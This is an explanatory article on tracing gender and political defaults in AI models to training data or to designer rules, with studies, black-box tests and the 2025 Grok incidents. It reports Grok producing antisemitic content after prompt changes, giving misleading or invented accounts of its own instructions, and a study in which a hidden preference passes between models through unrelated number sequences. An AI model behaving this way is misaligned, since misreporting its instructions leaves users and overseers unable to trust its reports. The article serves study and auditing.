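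OpenAI meant the repair to restore the original dataset, including its surplus of male executives, which it treated as a separate and harder problem. Reweighting also cannot recover the images that the filters discarded. If the filters removed most pictures of women at the beach, the model would train more often on the remaining pictures of women, but few of those would show a beach.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicate pictures to stop the model from reproducing its training data. This cut almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the filters did. In the company's tests, people slightly preferred the resulting pictures, but it reported no comparable check on how often "woman" and "man" appeared.

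### Animal stories with almost no female characters

A language model can also avoid a lopsided default by leaving gender out. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) examined this in *Neutrality Bites* using stories about talking animals, where they expected developers to have intervened less than in stories about doctors or flight attendants. They gave six models an unfinished line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere and then arrives, and asked for up to three sentences. They varied the animal, destination and temperature, collected 23,800 stories, and used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

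The animal was male in 41% of the stories and female in 2%. In the other 57%, it was called "it" or had no pronoun, and the last column of the table leaves those stories out.

| Writer | Neutral or ungendered | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
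| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models, river stories only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river stories only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The human figures come from 1,327 people who completed almost the same line for *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. They saw only the version in which the animal goes to the river, so the fair comparison is with the models' river stories. Female animals appeared about a fifth as often in those as in the human stories, and male animals were also somewhat rarer.

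Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutrality to guard against gender bias, and that this has nearly erased female characters. If so, neutrality must have displaced female characters at a much higher rate than male ones. Only 34.4% of the models' stories had a gendered animal. If the models had started from the human mix and made female and male animals neutral at the same rate, about 8.7% of all stories would have had a female animal and 25.7% a male one. The actual figures were 2.8% and 31.6%.

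The results for cats and birds give this idea some support. Finkley and colleagues describe them as the animals that people most often made female, and the models most often left these same animals neutral. In the river stories, the models left 89% of cats and 99% of birds without a gender, while people left 53% and 64%. But English writers often call a bird "it", and a model could learn that from its training text without any policy. The models also almost never used "they" for a single character, though a policy of inclusive language might have encouraged it.

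Comparing the models gives less support to the idea that neutrality reduced the share of female animals. Olmo 3 had the highest neutral share and the second-highest female share. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the neutral share fell by 24 points, but the female share fell too, and only the male share rose. If neutrality had been reducing the female share, that share might have risen. These comparisons can't settle the question, because the models differ in many other ways.

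A proper test would compare the same model with and without the suspected policy. In *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh told UW News that the models are largely proprietary, so "we can only poke at them from the outside". Outsiders can't see whether the neutral pronouns come from old text, raters' preferences or a written rule.

Olmo 3 is the exception because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and copies of the model from before and after each stage of post-training. Finkley and colleagues tested only a finished version, but researchers could give the same unfinished line to the base model and each later copy. If female animals were common in the base model's stories and became rare after one stage, while neutral ones increased, researchers could search that stage's training examples for the cause.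 If female animals were already rare in the base model, post-training could not be the cause. With 4,200 stories per copy, the standard error on a share of 3% is about 0.3 percentage points, so a large change would be easy to detect. The findings for Olmo 3 would not necessarily apply to GPT-5.1.

### A pull towards the ideal

When people say what is normal, they draw partly on what they approve of. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. A third estimated the average, a third gave the ideal and a third gave a normal amount. The first group put average television watching at about four hours, while the third group put the normal amount at about three. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, twice as many as the researchers expected by chance. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, in *What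 Comes to Mind?*, argue that the same mixture of the likely and the good determines which possibilities people think of.

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues looked for a similar pull in language models. They revised the paper in April 2025 and published it that July as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*.

Their most controlled experiment used an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed 100 people's hours of glubbing, averaging about 45, with a grade for each. More hours earned better grades in one version, and fewer hours did in another. In a control version, the best grades went to hours near the average. The researchers ran each version 100 times, asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours and, separately, to state the average. The stated average was about 45 every time. The sample averaged 46.7 when more hours earned better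 grades, 36.5 when fewer hours did, and 45.0 in the control. When the prompt had random grades or none, there was no significant shift.

GPT-4 could therefore report the average correctly and still pick a sample closer to the ideal. It might have treated the request as one for advice, since the prompts also included doctors' opinions of glubbing. But its samples still shifted, averaging 47.8 and 42.9, when the researchers told it to make sure the sample followed the distribution. Not every model consistently shifted toward the ideal. Mixtral, an open model, chose slightly more hours than its stated average even when shorter hours had the better grades.

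Sivaprasad and colleagues next asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a sample value for 500 real quantities. In 304 of the 444 usable results, the sample fell on the same side of the average as the ideal, compared with the 222 expected if both sides were equally likely.

That comparison is open to a serious objection, clearest in a smaller test in the paper's appendix. Many of GPT-4's samples for the test's 36 quantities, which come from the research on people, are absurd. It gave 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day, although it put the average at 2,400, and about 3 for daily minutes on social media, against an average of 144. Two thirds of the samples lie between 2.5 and 4. In a repeat with 40 quantities at a temperature of zero, every sample lies between 2 and 4. The model seems to have been returning much the same small number whatever the quantity, much as GPT-4o kept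 returning 42 when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random number.

The ideal is below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities, such as lies told or parking tickets received, so a low answer to these questions usually counts as a move towards the ideal, whatever its cause. Answering 3 to every question would put 26 of the 36 samples on the ideal side, compared with 24 for GPT-4. The test therefore provides no evidence of a pull towards the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues also used it to compare the model's shifts with people's, and took the lack of correlation (−0.02) as a sign that the model and people have different ideals. But a model that answered about 3 to every question would produce much the same correlation.

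The test of 500 quantities used full questions, such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?", while the appendix test used phrases like "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day". The full questions may have prevented the absurd answers. But the expected 222 assumes that, without any pull towards the ideal, a sample is equally likely to fall on either side of the average, which would be false if GPT-4 tends to give low numbers in general. A better check would use only quantities whose ideal is above the average, such as hours of exercise, because low answers there count against the theory. The appendix test has six of these, and GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side for two.

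The objection does not affect the glubbing experiment, where the samples were far from 3 and rose or fell with the grades. It also does not affect a test in which GPT-4 rated written descriptions on a seven-point scale. One described a 65-year-old grandmother who bakes delicious cookies and always wants to see her grandchildren. Another described a 70-year-old grandmother who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy and prefers to be alone. GPT-4 rated the second woman as closer to average (6.5 against 5.5) but the first as the better example of a grandmother (7 against 6.5).

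Of these experiments, the ratings come closest to a default about people, because a model asked for a story about "a grandmother" has to choose a particular grandmother to portray. However, one of the three questions behind the last score was whether the woman was a "good example", and that wording invites approval. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that the pull may underlie biases about gender and other characteristics, but they did not measure who appears in generated stories.

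They also compared base models with their post-trained versions. For Meta's Llama 3, the proportion of samples on the ideal side rose from 61% to 72% in the smaller model and from 73% to 78% in the larger one. The researchers conclude that the pull begins in pretraining and grows afterwards, although this test may have the weakness described above. Their summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the origin of the ideals as an open question. One plausible source is advice in the training text. Text about television contains recommendations as well as surveys, so a model that copied it faithfully could give a figure between the recommended and surveyed ones.

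### When one model's output trains another

Developers often train models on the outputs of other models, sometimes deliberately, as the Lens team did with its captions, and sometimes unknowingly, when they collect generated pictures and text from the web. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that training pulls a language model towards the frequencies in published text, whether people or other models wrote that text.

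One developer's rule can therefore become another's data. Suppose developer A's system secretly adds "woman" to half of all CEO prompts, as DALL·E 2's hidden words might have done, so that half of the CEOs it generates are women. Users post the pictures with their own prompts as captions, without the added word. Developer B then collects 100 of these pictures along with 900 photographs of CEOs, 75% of them men. In B's combined data, 72.5% of the CEOs are men, and B's model learns that share. An inspection of B's system would find no rule about CEOs, because nobody at B wrote one. If A drops its rule, B's default stays the same until B retrains.

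Riis also studied what happens when models repeatedly train on text from earlier models. One effect is drift, the loss of rare items by chance. If a word has frequency p and a new batch contains M words, the probability that the batch lacks the word is (1 − p)^M. For a batch of 1,000 words, that is about 37% for a word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, but only about 0.004% for a word with a frequency of 1 in 100. A word that disappears from all the training text cannot return without new material. If the same reasoning applies to pictures, drift could erase a group that rarely appears in a particular job, but it would hardly change a 75/25 split in a large dataset.

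Systematic sharpening is a greater danger to such a split. If each model samples at a temperature of 0.5 and the next model trains only on its output, a 75% share of men becomes 90% after one round and almost 99% after two. Fresh data limits the effect. If half of every new dataset consists of original pictures, 75% of them showing men, the share of men in the data settles at about 86%. Riis's theorems concern very simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and he presents them as an idealised case, not a description of modern systems.

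Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a preference from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They instructed a model to express a love of owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything else. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally did not appear when the two models were built on different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no message about owls that models in general could pick up.

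A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose two models start from the same weights, and the first model's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its output for an input x changes by about J_xΔ, where J_x measures how strongly each weight affects that output. Training the second model to match the first one's outputs moves its weights in the direction Σ J_xᵀJ_xΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is Σ ‖J_xΔ‖², which is never negative. Imitating the first model on any inputs, even strings of numbers, therefore tends to reproduce part of its change. This is not guaranteed if the second model starts from different weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, though it explains the owl experiment only loosely, because the preference there came from an instruction, not from a change in the weights.

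The owl experiment did not test defaults about who appears in pictures or stories. If such defaults spread in the same way, a rule about executives could reach a later model through examples that mention no people, and a search of the data would miss it. The effect depends on the two models sharing a base model, so it could occur between successive versions that a company builds from one base, but usually not when a rival trains a different base model on the same outputs.

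In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on generated pictures makes later models more biased. They replaced growing shares of the photographs in two captioned datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained CLIP and captioning models on the results. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. They considered blurry faces in the generated pictures and biases already in the original photographs as possible reasons. The later models recognised or described pictures but did not generate them, so the experiment does not show whether a generator trained on generated pictures would draw even fewer women as CEOs.

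### Fitting the cases into the three categories

The change caused by OpenAI's filters was a side effect that depended on both the data and the choice to filter. If the filters had discarded the same proportion of images of women as of men, both among CEOs and among everyone else, the gender balance would not have changed. It therefore makes little sense to attribute one part of the change to the data and the rest to the filters. Designers wrote the reweighting rule, but they aimed it at restoring the inherited pattern that existed before filtering.

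If Finkley and colleagues are right about neutrality, a single policy belongs in two categories, depending on which feature of the stories someone measures. The frequent use of "it" would be the result of a rule the designers wrote, and the scarcity of female animals would be a side effect of that rule.

When a model's answers lean towards an ideal because of its pretraining text, that pattern is inherited, even if the answers differ from how people actually live. A researcher who compared the answers only with official statistics could wrongly conclude that a developer had added the difference later.

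When developer B trains a model on output from developer A's model, the same pattern can fall into a different category in each system. If A wrote a rule setting the share of women among executives, B's model can inherit that share from the data. Someone who could inspect all of B's data and code might still need A's records to find out that anyone had chosen it.

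## What can an outsider tell from prompts and outputs?

Most people who study a commercial chatbot or image generator can't see its weights, training data or developer's instructions. They can only send prompts and examine the outputs, which researchers call black-box testing. They can't tell much about the cause of a pattern from a single count of outputs, because a nearly even split could come from balanced data or from a rule that offsets lopsided data.

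Outsiders can occasionally see a designer's rule directly in a product's output. DALL·E 2 once drew hidden words on a sign, and OpenAI's programming interface returned rewritten prompts. Otherwise, outsiders have to find situations where an inherited pattern and a designer's rule would lead to different outputs.

### Everyday subjects

If a model's outputs are lopsided for thousands of ordinary subjects, in directions that follow familiar stereotypes, the pattern is probably inherited from the training data. Developers have good reason to write rules about executives and doctors, because journalists and researchers often test those prompts, but little reason to write one about raking leaves. A rule would also change only the subjects it covers. If it covered every generic person, like OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2, it would move very different subjects towards the same share of women.

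Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Their 3,217 prompts, none of which mentioned gender, covered 1,405 activities that US online workers had reported, 737 kinds of place, 500 objects and 575 occupations. They generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open image models. After they removed pictures with no person of recognisable gender and pictures that showed both men and women, 2,293,295 remained. The model that labelled perceived gender agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 test photographs.

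Women made up about 88% of the people in pictures of baby care, 85% in pictures of crafts and 63% in pictures with fruit. They made up 21% in pictures with metal objects, 13% in pictures of watching television and 8% in pictures of car maintenance. Developers are unlikely to have produced these differences on purpose, because they would have needed to write separate instructions for fruit and metal.

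The models also drew more men than women overall, but this is weaker evidence that they inherited an imbalance. A single general instruction could raise the share of men in every subject, as could a side effect, such as a filter that discards more pictures of women. Sampling settings may also have enlarged the differences between subjects, since the researchers mostly used the settings each developer recommended. The five models gave similar results, but three come from Stability AI and two from Black Forest Labs, so they are not five independent confirmations.

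Policy can also affect what a model writes about ordinary subjects. A general preference for neutral language may have shaped even the talking-animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected.

### Small changes in wording

An inherited default should shift as someone adds detail to a prompt, because each word brings its own associations from the training data. Under a rule that assigns gender at random whenever the prompt leaves it open, the share of each gender should stay roughly the same with or without the added detail.

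Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for details that shift the share most. They instructed a language model to write gender-neutral prompts and scored each candidate prompt s with

J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ log P̄(a | s).

P(s) is the probability the language model gives to the prompt s, and including it favours natural wording. P̄(a | s) is the estimated probability that the picture will show gender a, averaged over several runs, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. The estimate comes from small classifiers that read the image model's internal activations, so running the search requires some access to the model's internals, but anyone can then try the prompts it finds.

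In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% of the images generated for "artist" showed men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. Averages over many prompts moved less. Men made up 62% of artists with ordinary continuations of the prompt and 77% with continuations that a search had chosen to favour men. The researchers removed prompts that revealed gender before counting, but one of their printed examples still reveals it by describing a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

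The same study shows that such shifts can exist alongside a rule. Plitsis and colleagues also tested a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had trained to produce balanced results. It drew men 49% of the time with standard occupation prompts, but 76% of the time with prompts found by searching for male-leaning wording. The training had balanced results for the standard prompts but left associations in place for others. An outsider who saw only the shifts might conclude that nobody had intervened, although the training target was a rule written by designers.

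Trying many wordings also creates false discoveries. Suppose the true share of men is 58% for each of 50 wordings, and someone generates 20 pictures per wording. There is about an 83% chance that at least one wording will produce men in 80% or more of its pictures (16 of 20). Generating a new set of pictures for the most extreme wording corrects this.

A default can appear in every output without being a designer's rule. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six open image models for portraits of people in five hospital jobs. Each prompt had either no adjective or one of four ("aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral"), and they generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, job and wording. All 3,000 nurses were women. The researchers ran the models on their own computers, so hidden prompt rewriting could not have caused this. Developers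 could still have trained a rule into the weights, but few would choose to have no male nurses at all.

A very strong association can hide the effect of an adjective. If an adjective cuts the odds that a picture shows a woman to a fifth of what they were, it lowers a 50% share of women to 17%, but a 99.9% share only to 99.5%. At 99.5%, a set of 100 pictures would still contain no men about 60% of the time.

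### Jumps between similar wordings

Some rules depend on a particular word. Suppose a developer's software checks each prompt for job titles on a list and adds "man" or "woman" at random when it finds one. If the list includes "CEO" but not "chief executive", the software will treat two prompts with almost the same meaning differently.

In an invented test, someone requests 100 portraits with each wording, every time in a fresh session. "A portrait of a CEO" produces 48 women and "a portrait of a chief executive" produces 12. The combined share is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives

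z = (0.48 − 0.12) / √[0.30 × 0.70 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.36 / 0.0648 ≈ 5.6.

If both wordings produced the same share of women, a difference this large would occur less than once in ten million tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 to 48 percentage points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and so are labelling errors, unless they affected the two sets of outputs very differently.

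The result still doesn't prove that a rule exists, because the model may have learned different associations for the two phrases. Even a small learned difference could produce this result. Suppose the learned share of women is 49.6% for "CEO" and 40.2% for "chief executive", and sampling raises the odds to the fifth power, as a temperature of 0.2 would for a single choice between the two genders. The shares become 48% and 12%, as in the invented test, even though the system contains no list of job titles.

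Vandewiele and colleagues found larger jumps than this in open models. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of men across their five versions of each prompt.

| Model | Person requested | Lowest share of men | Highest share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Paramedic | 21% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Paramedic | 20% | 82% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Surgeon | 5% ("beautiful") | 67% ("corporate") |
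| HiDream-I1-dev | Hospital director | 15% ("beautiful") | 72% (no adjective) |
| Qwen-Image | Hospital director | 100% | 100% |

"Beautiful" and "corporate" are not synonyms, so these results don't show how often learned patterns change sharply between phrases with the same meaning. Girrbach and colleagues came closer to testing that. They began each prompt in five ways ("a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague") and found only slight differences in the overall share of women. But an average over thousands of prompts can stay almost the same even if a few of them change a lot. With at most 40 pictures for each version of a prompt, the standard error of the share of women in a single version can reach about eight percentage points or slightly more.

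A better test would use many pairs of job titles. If software adds a random gender to the titles on its list, those titles should all produce about 50% women, whether the job is nurse or carpenter. Titles missing from the list should still produce different shares of women. If the model had instead learned the differences within pairs, there would be no reason for one title from every pair to produce about the same share.

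Even this test would miss many rules. A language model that rewrites prompts, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3, can treat "chief executive" and "CEO" as equivalent, so its rule may apply to both, with no sharp boundary between them.

### Historical prompts

For some prompts, showing a varied group of people would be a mistake. If asked for a German soldier in 1943, a model following a pattern inherited from its training data should produce a white man, while a model following a rule that ignores the setting should produce a mix of races, as Gemini did.

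A few pictures can be strong evidence of a designers' rule. Suppose a model that follows its data would draw a Black soldier in 0.1% of pictures, and a system with a broad rule would do so in 10%. A set of 20 pictures would include at least one Black soldier about 2% of the time without the rule and 88% of the time with it, so this result is about 44 times as likely if the rule exists.

Other prompts give less clear evidence. Films and stage productions sometimes cast actors of a different race from the historical figures they play, and pictures of those productions may be captioned with the figures' names. A model could learn from these pictures to produce a mix of races that looks like the result of a designers' rule.

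An outsider can't conclude from historically accurate pictures that there is no rule, either. The developer may have written an exception for historical settings, or the system may recognise those settings without one. GPT-4o's image generator did well on OpenAI's test of historical prompts, although the company wanted more variety for generic prompts.

### Different products, companies and dates

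Many companies offer a model both in an app and through a programming interface (API) that other software uses to send requests. A pattern in the weights should appear in both, while a rule in the app's system prompt or rewriter should appear only in the app.

In practice, the API may serve a different version of the model from the app, use different sampling settings, or add instructions of its own. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists text that xAI inserts into requests sent through its API. Even if the app and the API give the same results, post-training could have put a rule in the weights.

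Outsiders can also compare different companies' generators. In Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026), a product developer asked ChatGPT in April 2026 for one picture of a person in each of 11 jobs. Nine of the people looked white and seven were men. The developer planned to repeat the test on other companies' generators, reasoning that similar results would suggest they had inherited the same imbalance, while different results would suggest design choices.

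The open models cast doubt on the second half of that reasoning. Averaged over all the adjectives, men made up 9% of paramedics in FLUX.1-dev and 100% in HunyuanImage 2.1, and neither involved hidden prompt rewriting. Different training data, captions or post-training could produce such a gap without any rule about gender. Agreement between models is also ambiguous, because companies may adopt similar rules or train on one another's outputs.

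The date when behaviour changes can provide better evidence. An inherited default should stay the same until the developer changes the model, whereas a company can edit a system prompt in minutes. A sudden change in behaviour on the day of an update therefore suggests that the update caused it, but one release can include a new model, new instructions and new settings. The evidence is stronger if the company reverses a single change and the old behaviour returns.

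### Grok in May and July 2025

Outsiders can rarely check their guesses against a disclosed cause. They could do so twice in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that users of the social network X can bring into public conversations. Both incidents involved political answers rather than pictures of people, but they posed the same problem of inferring an instruction from outputs.

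On 14 May, Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, users had asked about a streaming service's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. South Africa would not be a likely continuation of ordinary text about those subjects, and the behaviour had started abruptly. Users inferred that someone had instructed Grok to raise the topic.

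They were broadly right. xAI announced that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to require review of future changes.

The outputs had not revealed where the instruction was. In *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, Landymore reports another theory, from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Fraser suspected that a separate program had received the instruction and was feeding Grok a "Post Analysis" of each conversation, in which case Grok's own system prompt would have contained nothing unusual. Either arrangement could have produced the same replies. xAI's statement pointed to the prompt, but according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, the company did not disclose how the model had been changed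 or who had changed it.

The July incident was harder to interpret because two changes came close together. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added instructions to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users could read these, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints that the new instructions had pushed Grok to the right.

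On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, linked this behaviour to the "politically incorrect" line added to Grok's system prompt the previous weekend. xAI removed the line that Tuesday.

xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a software update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation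 engaging.

xAI said it identified these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. This is much stronger evidence than matching an update to a date, but xAI published no counts from the tests. The timing fits its account fairly well, since the weekend line was in place before the night of 7 July and the reported outburst came the next day. The weekend line may still have played a part, because both sets of instructions were active on Tuesday and may have reinforced each other.

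None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said the lines made Grok follow the views already expressed in a conversation, including hateful ones, to be engaging. If so, developers wrote rules about tone, and the antisemitism was a side effect that drew on users' posts and probably on text from Grok's training. Someone who inferred from the outputs that Grok had a rule favouring antisemitism would have been wrong, even though particular instructions had caused those outputs.

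A separate test shows that xAI's changes to the system prompt affected Grok's political answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published or used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If the underlying model stays the same, this method isolates the effect of the prompt.

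With the prompt from 16 May, Grok did not answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the prompt from 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A business version without xAI's public instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

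The changes were less uniform in direction than that conclusion suggests. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by 11 July, updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left. Most of the leftward changes concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An outsider can therefore show that a prompt changed the answers, but can't infer its author's aim from every change.

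### Published system prompts

The Times could run its test because it had xAI's old prompts. Of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute examined in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading chatbots. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still singled out Anthropic for publishing both its system prompts and its specifications for how models should behave.

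A published prompt can confirm that a rule exists, but a rule's absence from the prompt is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic's published prompts cover its web and mobile apps but not its API, and the software developer Simon Willison found that they omitted the descriptions of tools the model could use. A prompt also doesn't show what developers taught the model in post-training, or what a separate prompt rewriter adds.

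Published records may also be incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched xAI's earlier published prompts for the line about not being afraid to offend, which the company had blamed for the July incident, and didn't find it. Someone relying on those records would have missed one of the most important instructions.

A model sometimes behaves as if it were following a rule that isn't in its prompt. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the official system prompt didn't tell it to do this and instead asked for sources representing all sides.

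xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for the views of the company or Musk. The company then added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. If the explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to consult Musk, and the designer-written rule came afterwards, to stop it.

### Asking the model

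Users often try to find out whether a rule caused an output by asking the chatbot what its rules are. The chatbot can sometimes quote its system prompt, because that text is part of its input. It has no similar record of its training examples, or of changes that other software makes to a request. Its answer is generated like any other output, and may repeat a user's suggestion or a news story.

A model's description of its behaviour can also be wrong when no secret is involved. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o could describe a split that it failed to reproduce. Similarly, a model's description could put the share of women among its fictional executives at half when almost all of them are men.

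Grok's accounts of itself in 2025 were sometimes right in substance, but users couldn't tell when to trust them. On 14 May, it replied to CNBC that it appeared to have been instructed to discuss "white genocide". NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that the reply cited posts on X and press coverage of Grok's behaviour, so Grok was partly repeating what outsiders had already guessed. By the next morning, it was answering that nobody had programmed it to promote such claims. xAI's statement supports the first answer. The second may have described a corrected prompt, but it was misleading about the previous day.

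Grok also produced text labeled as the "verbatim" instruction, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared with a warning that it might be invented. xAI confirmed that someone had added a political instruction, but not that this was its wording. Fraser thought the quoted text was probably a reconstruction from the available evidence. A convincing reconstruction can have the right gist even if none of its sentences match the original.

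Marcus reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI echoes antisemitic tropes after latest 'politically incorrect' update* that, in July, Grok's replies attributed its repetition of antisemitic claims to a "July 5 update". That matched what users were saying about the weekend's changes, but xAI later traced the fault to the night of 7 July. SpaceDaily reported that when Grok 4 was consulting Musk's posts, its replies denied that it had instructions to do so. This time the denial matched the published prompt, but it didn't explain the behaviour.

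Leading questions make such answers even less reliable. One user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, whether an explicit instruction was stopping it from showing its system prompt, and it answered "Yes". Willison later added that the website might have failed to display text containing certain formatting tags.

These incidents attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often chatbots describe their instructions correctly. An instruction quoted by a chatbot is more credible if several people get the same wording in fresh sessions without suggesting it, and if the outputs change when someone adds or removes that wording through the API. If the chatbot can search the web, agreement between sessions isn't enough, because they may all be copying the same post.

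## What can be told from training stages, weights and data?

Developers can search a model's training data for the source of an output, measure the same default at different points in training, follow a preference through the network, or train the model again with something changed. Anyone else can do the same with a fully open model, whose developer has released its weights, its training data and copies saved during training. These methods support causal claims of very different strength. A search only finds training text that resembles an output, whereas retraining shows what the model does when its data are different.

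### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the entire training data of the open OLMo language models for stretches of text that match an answer word for word. For OLMo 2 32B, the data comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest matching stretches and keeps the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It estimates the rarity of each stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents per stretch and ranks them by how well their words match the prompt and the answer. Tracing an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds.

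This works well for distinctive phrases. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched one of its lines to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. But a default for gender depends on some of the most common words in English. If a model writes "he" in 75 of 100 stories about a CEO, a filter for rare phrases will tend to discard the short, ordinary phrases that make up the pattern. Finding ten documents that contain "the CEO said he" also doesn't show how many others contain "the CEO said she".

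Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's, because each new name broke the match. Changing "he" to "she" would break a match in the same way, so OLMoTrace might not trace a story about a woman to the stories about men that shaped its plot.

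Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes. An experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well word matching finds the documents a model learned from. They took science questions that a small OLMo 2 model had just learned to answer, removed the training documents whose words best matched those questions, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy fell from 90% to 48%, so many of the matching documents mattered. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 25%, so the model was still learning from documents the search had missed. On a broader set of exam questions, accuracy fell only from 90% to 76%.

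The index behind OLMoTrace can also count how often a phrase occurs in the full training data, which is more useful for studying a default than retrieving matching passages. A researcher could compare the counts for "the CEO said he" and "the CEO said she". This would give the same kind of correlational evidence as the LAION-400M audit.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate what would happen if developers removed a training example and trained again, without doing the retraining. Suppose training has found the weights θ that give the lowest total loss. Removing one example e upsets the balance slightly, and the lowest point moves. For a small change, the effect on some behaviour f is

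change in f ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(e, θ).

∇ℓ(e, θ) is the slope of the loss on the removed example, which measures how much that loss changes when each weight changes slightly. H contains the second derivatives of the total loss on the training data and measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. ∇f(θ) measures how much the behaviour changes when the weights change.

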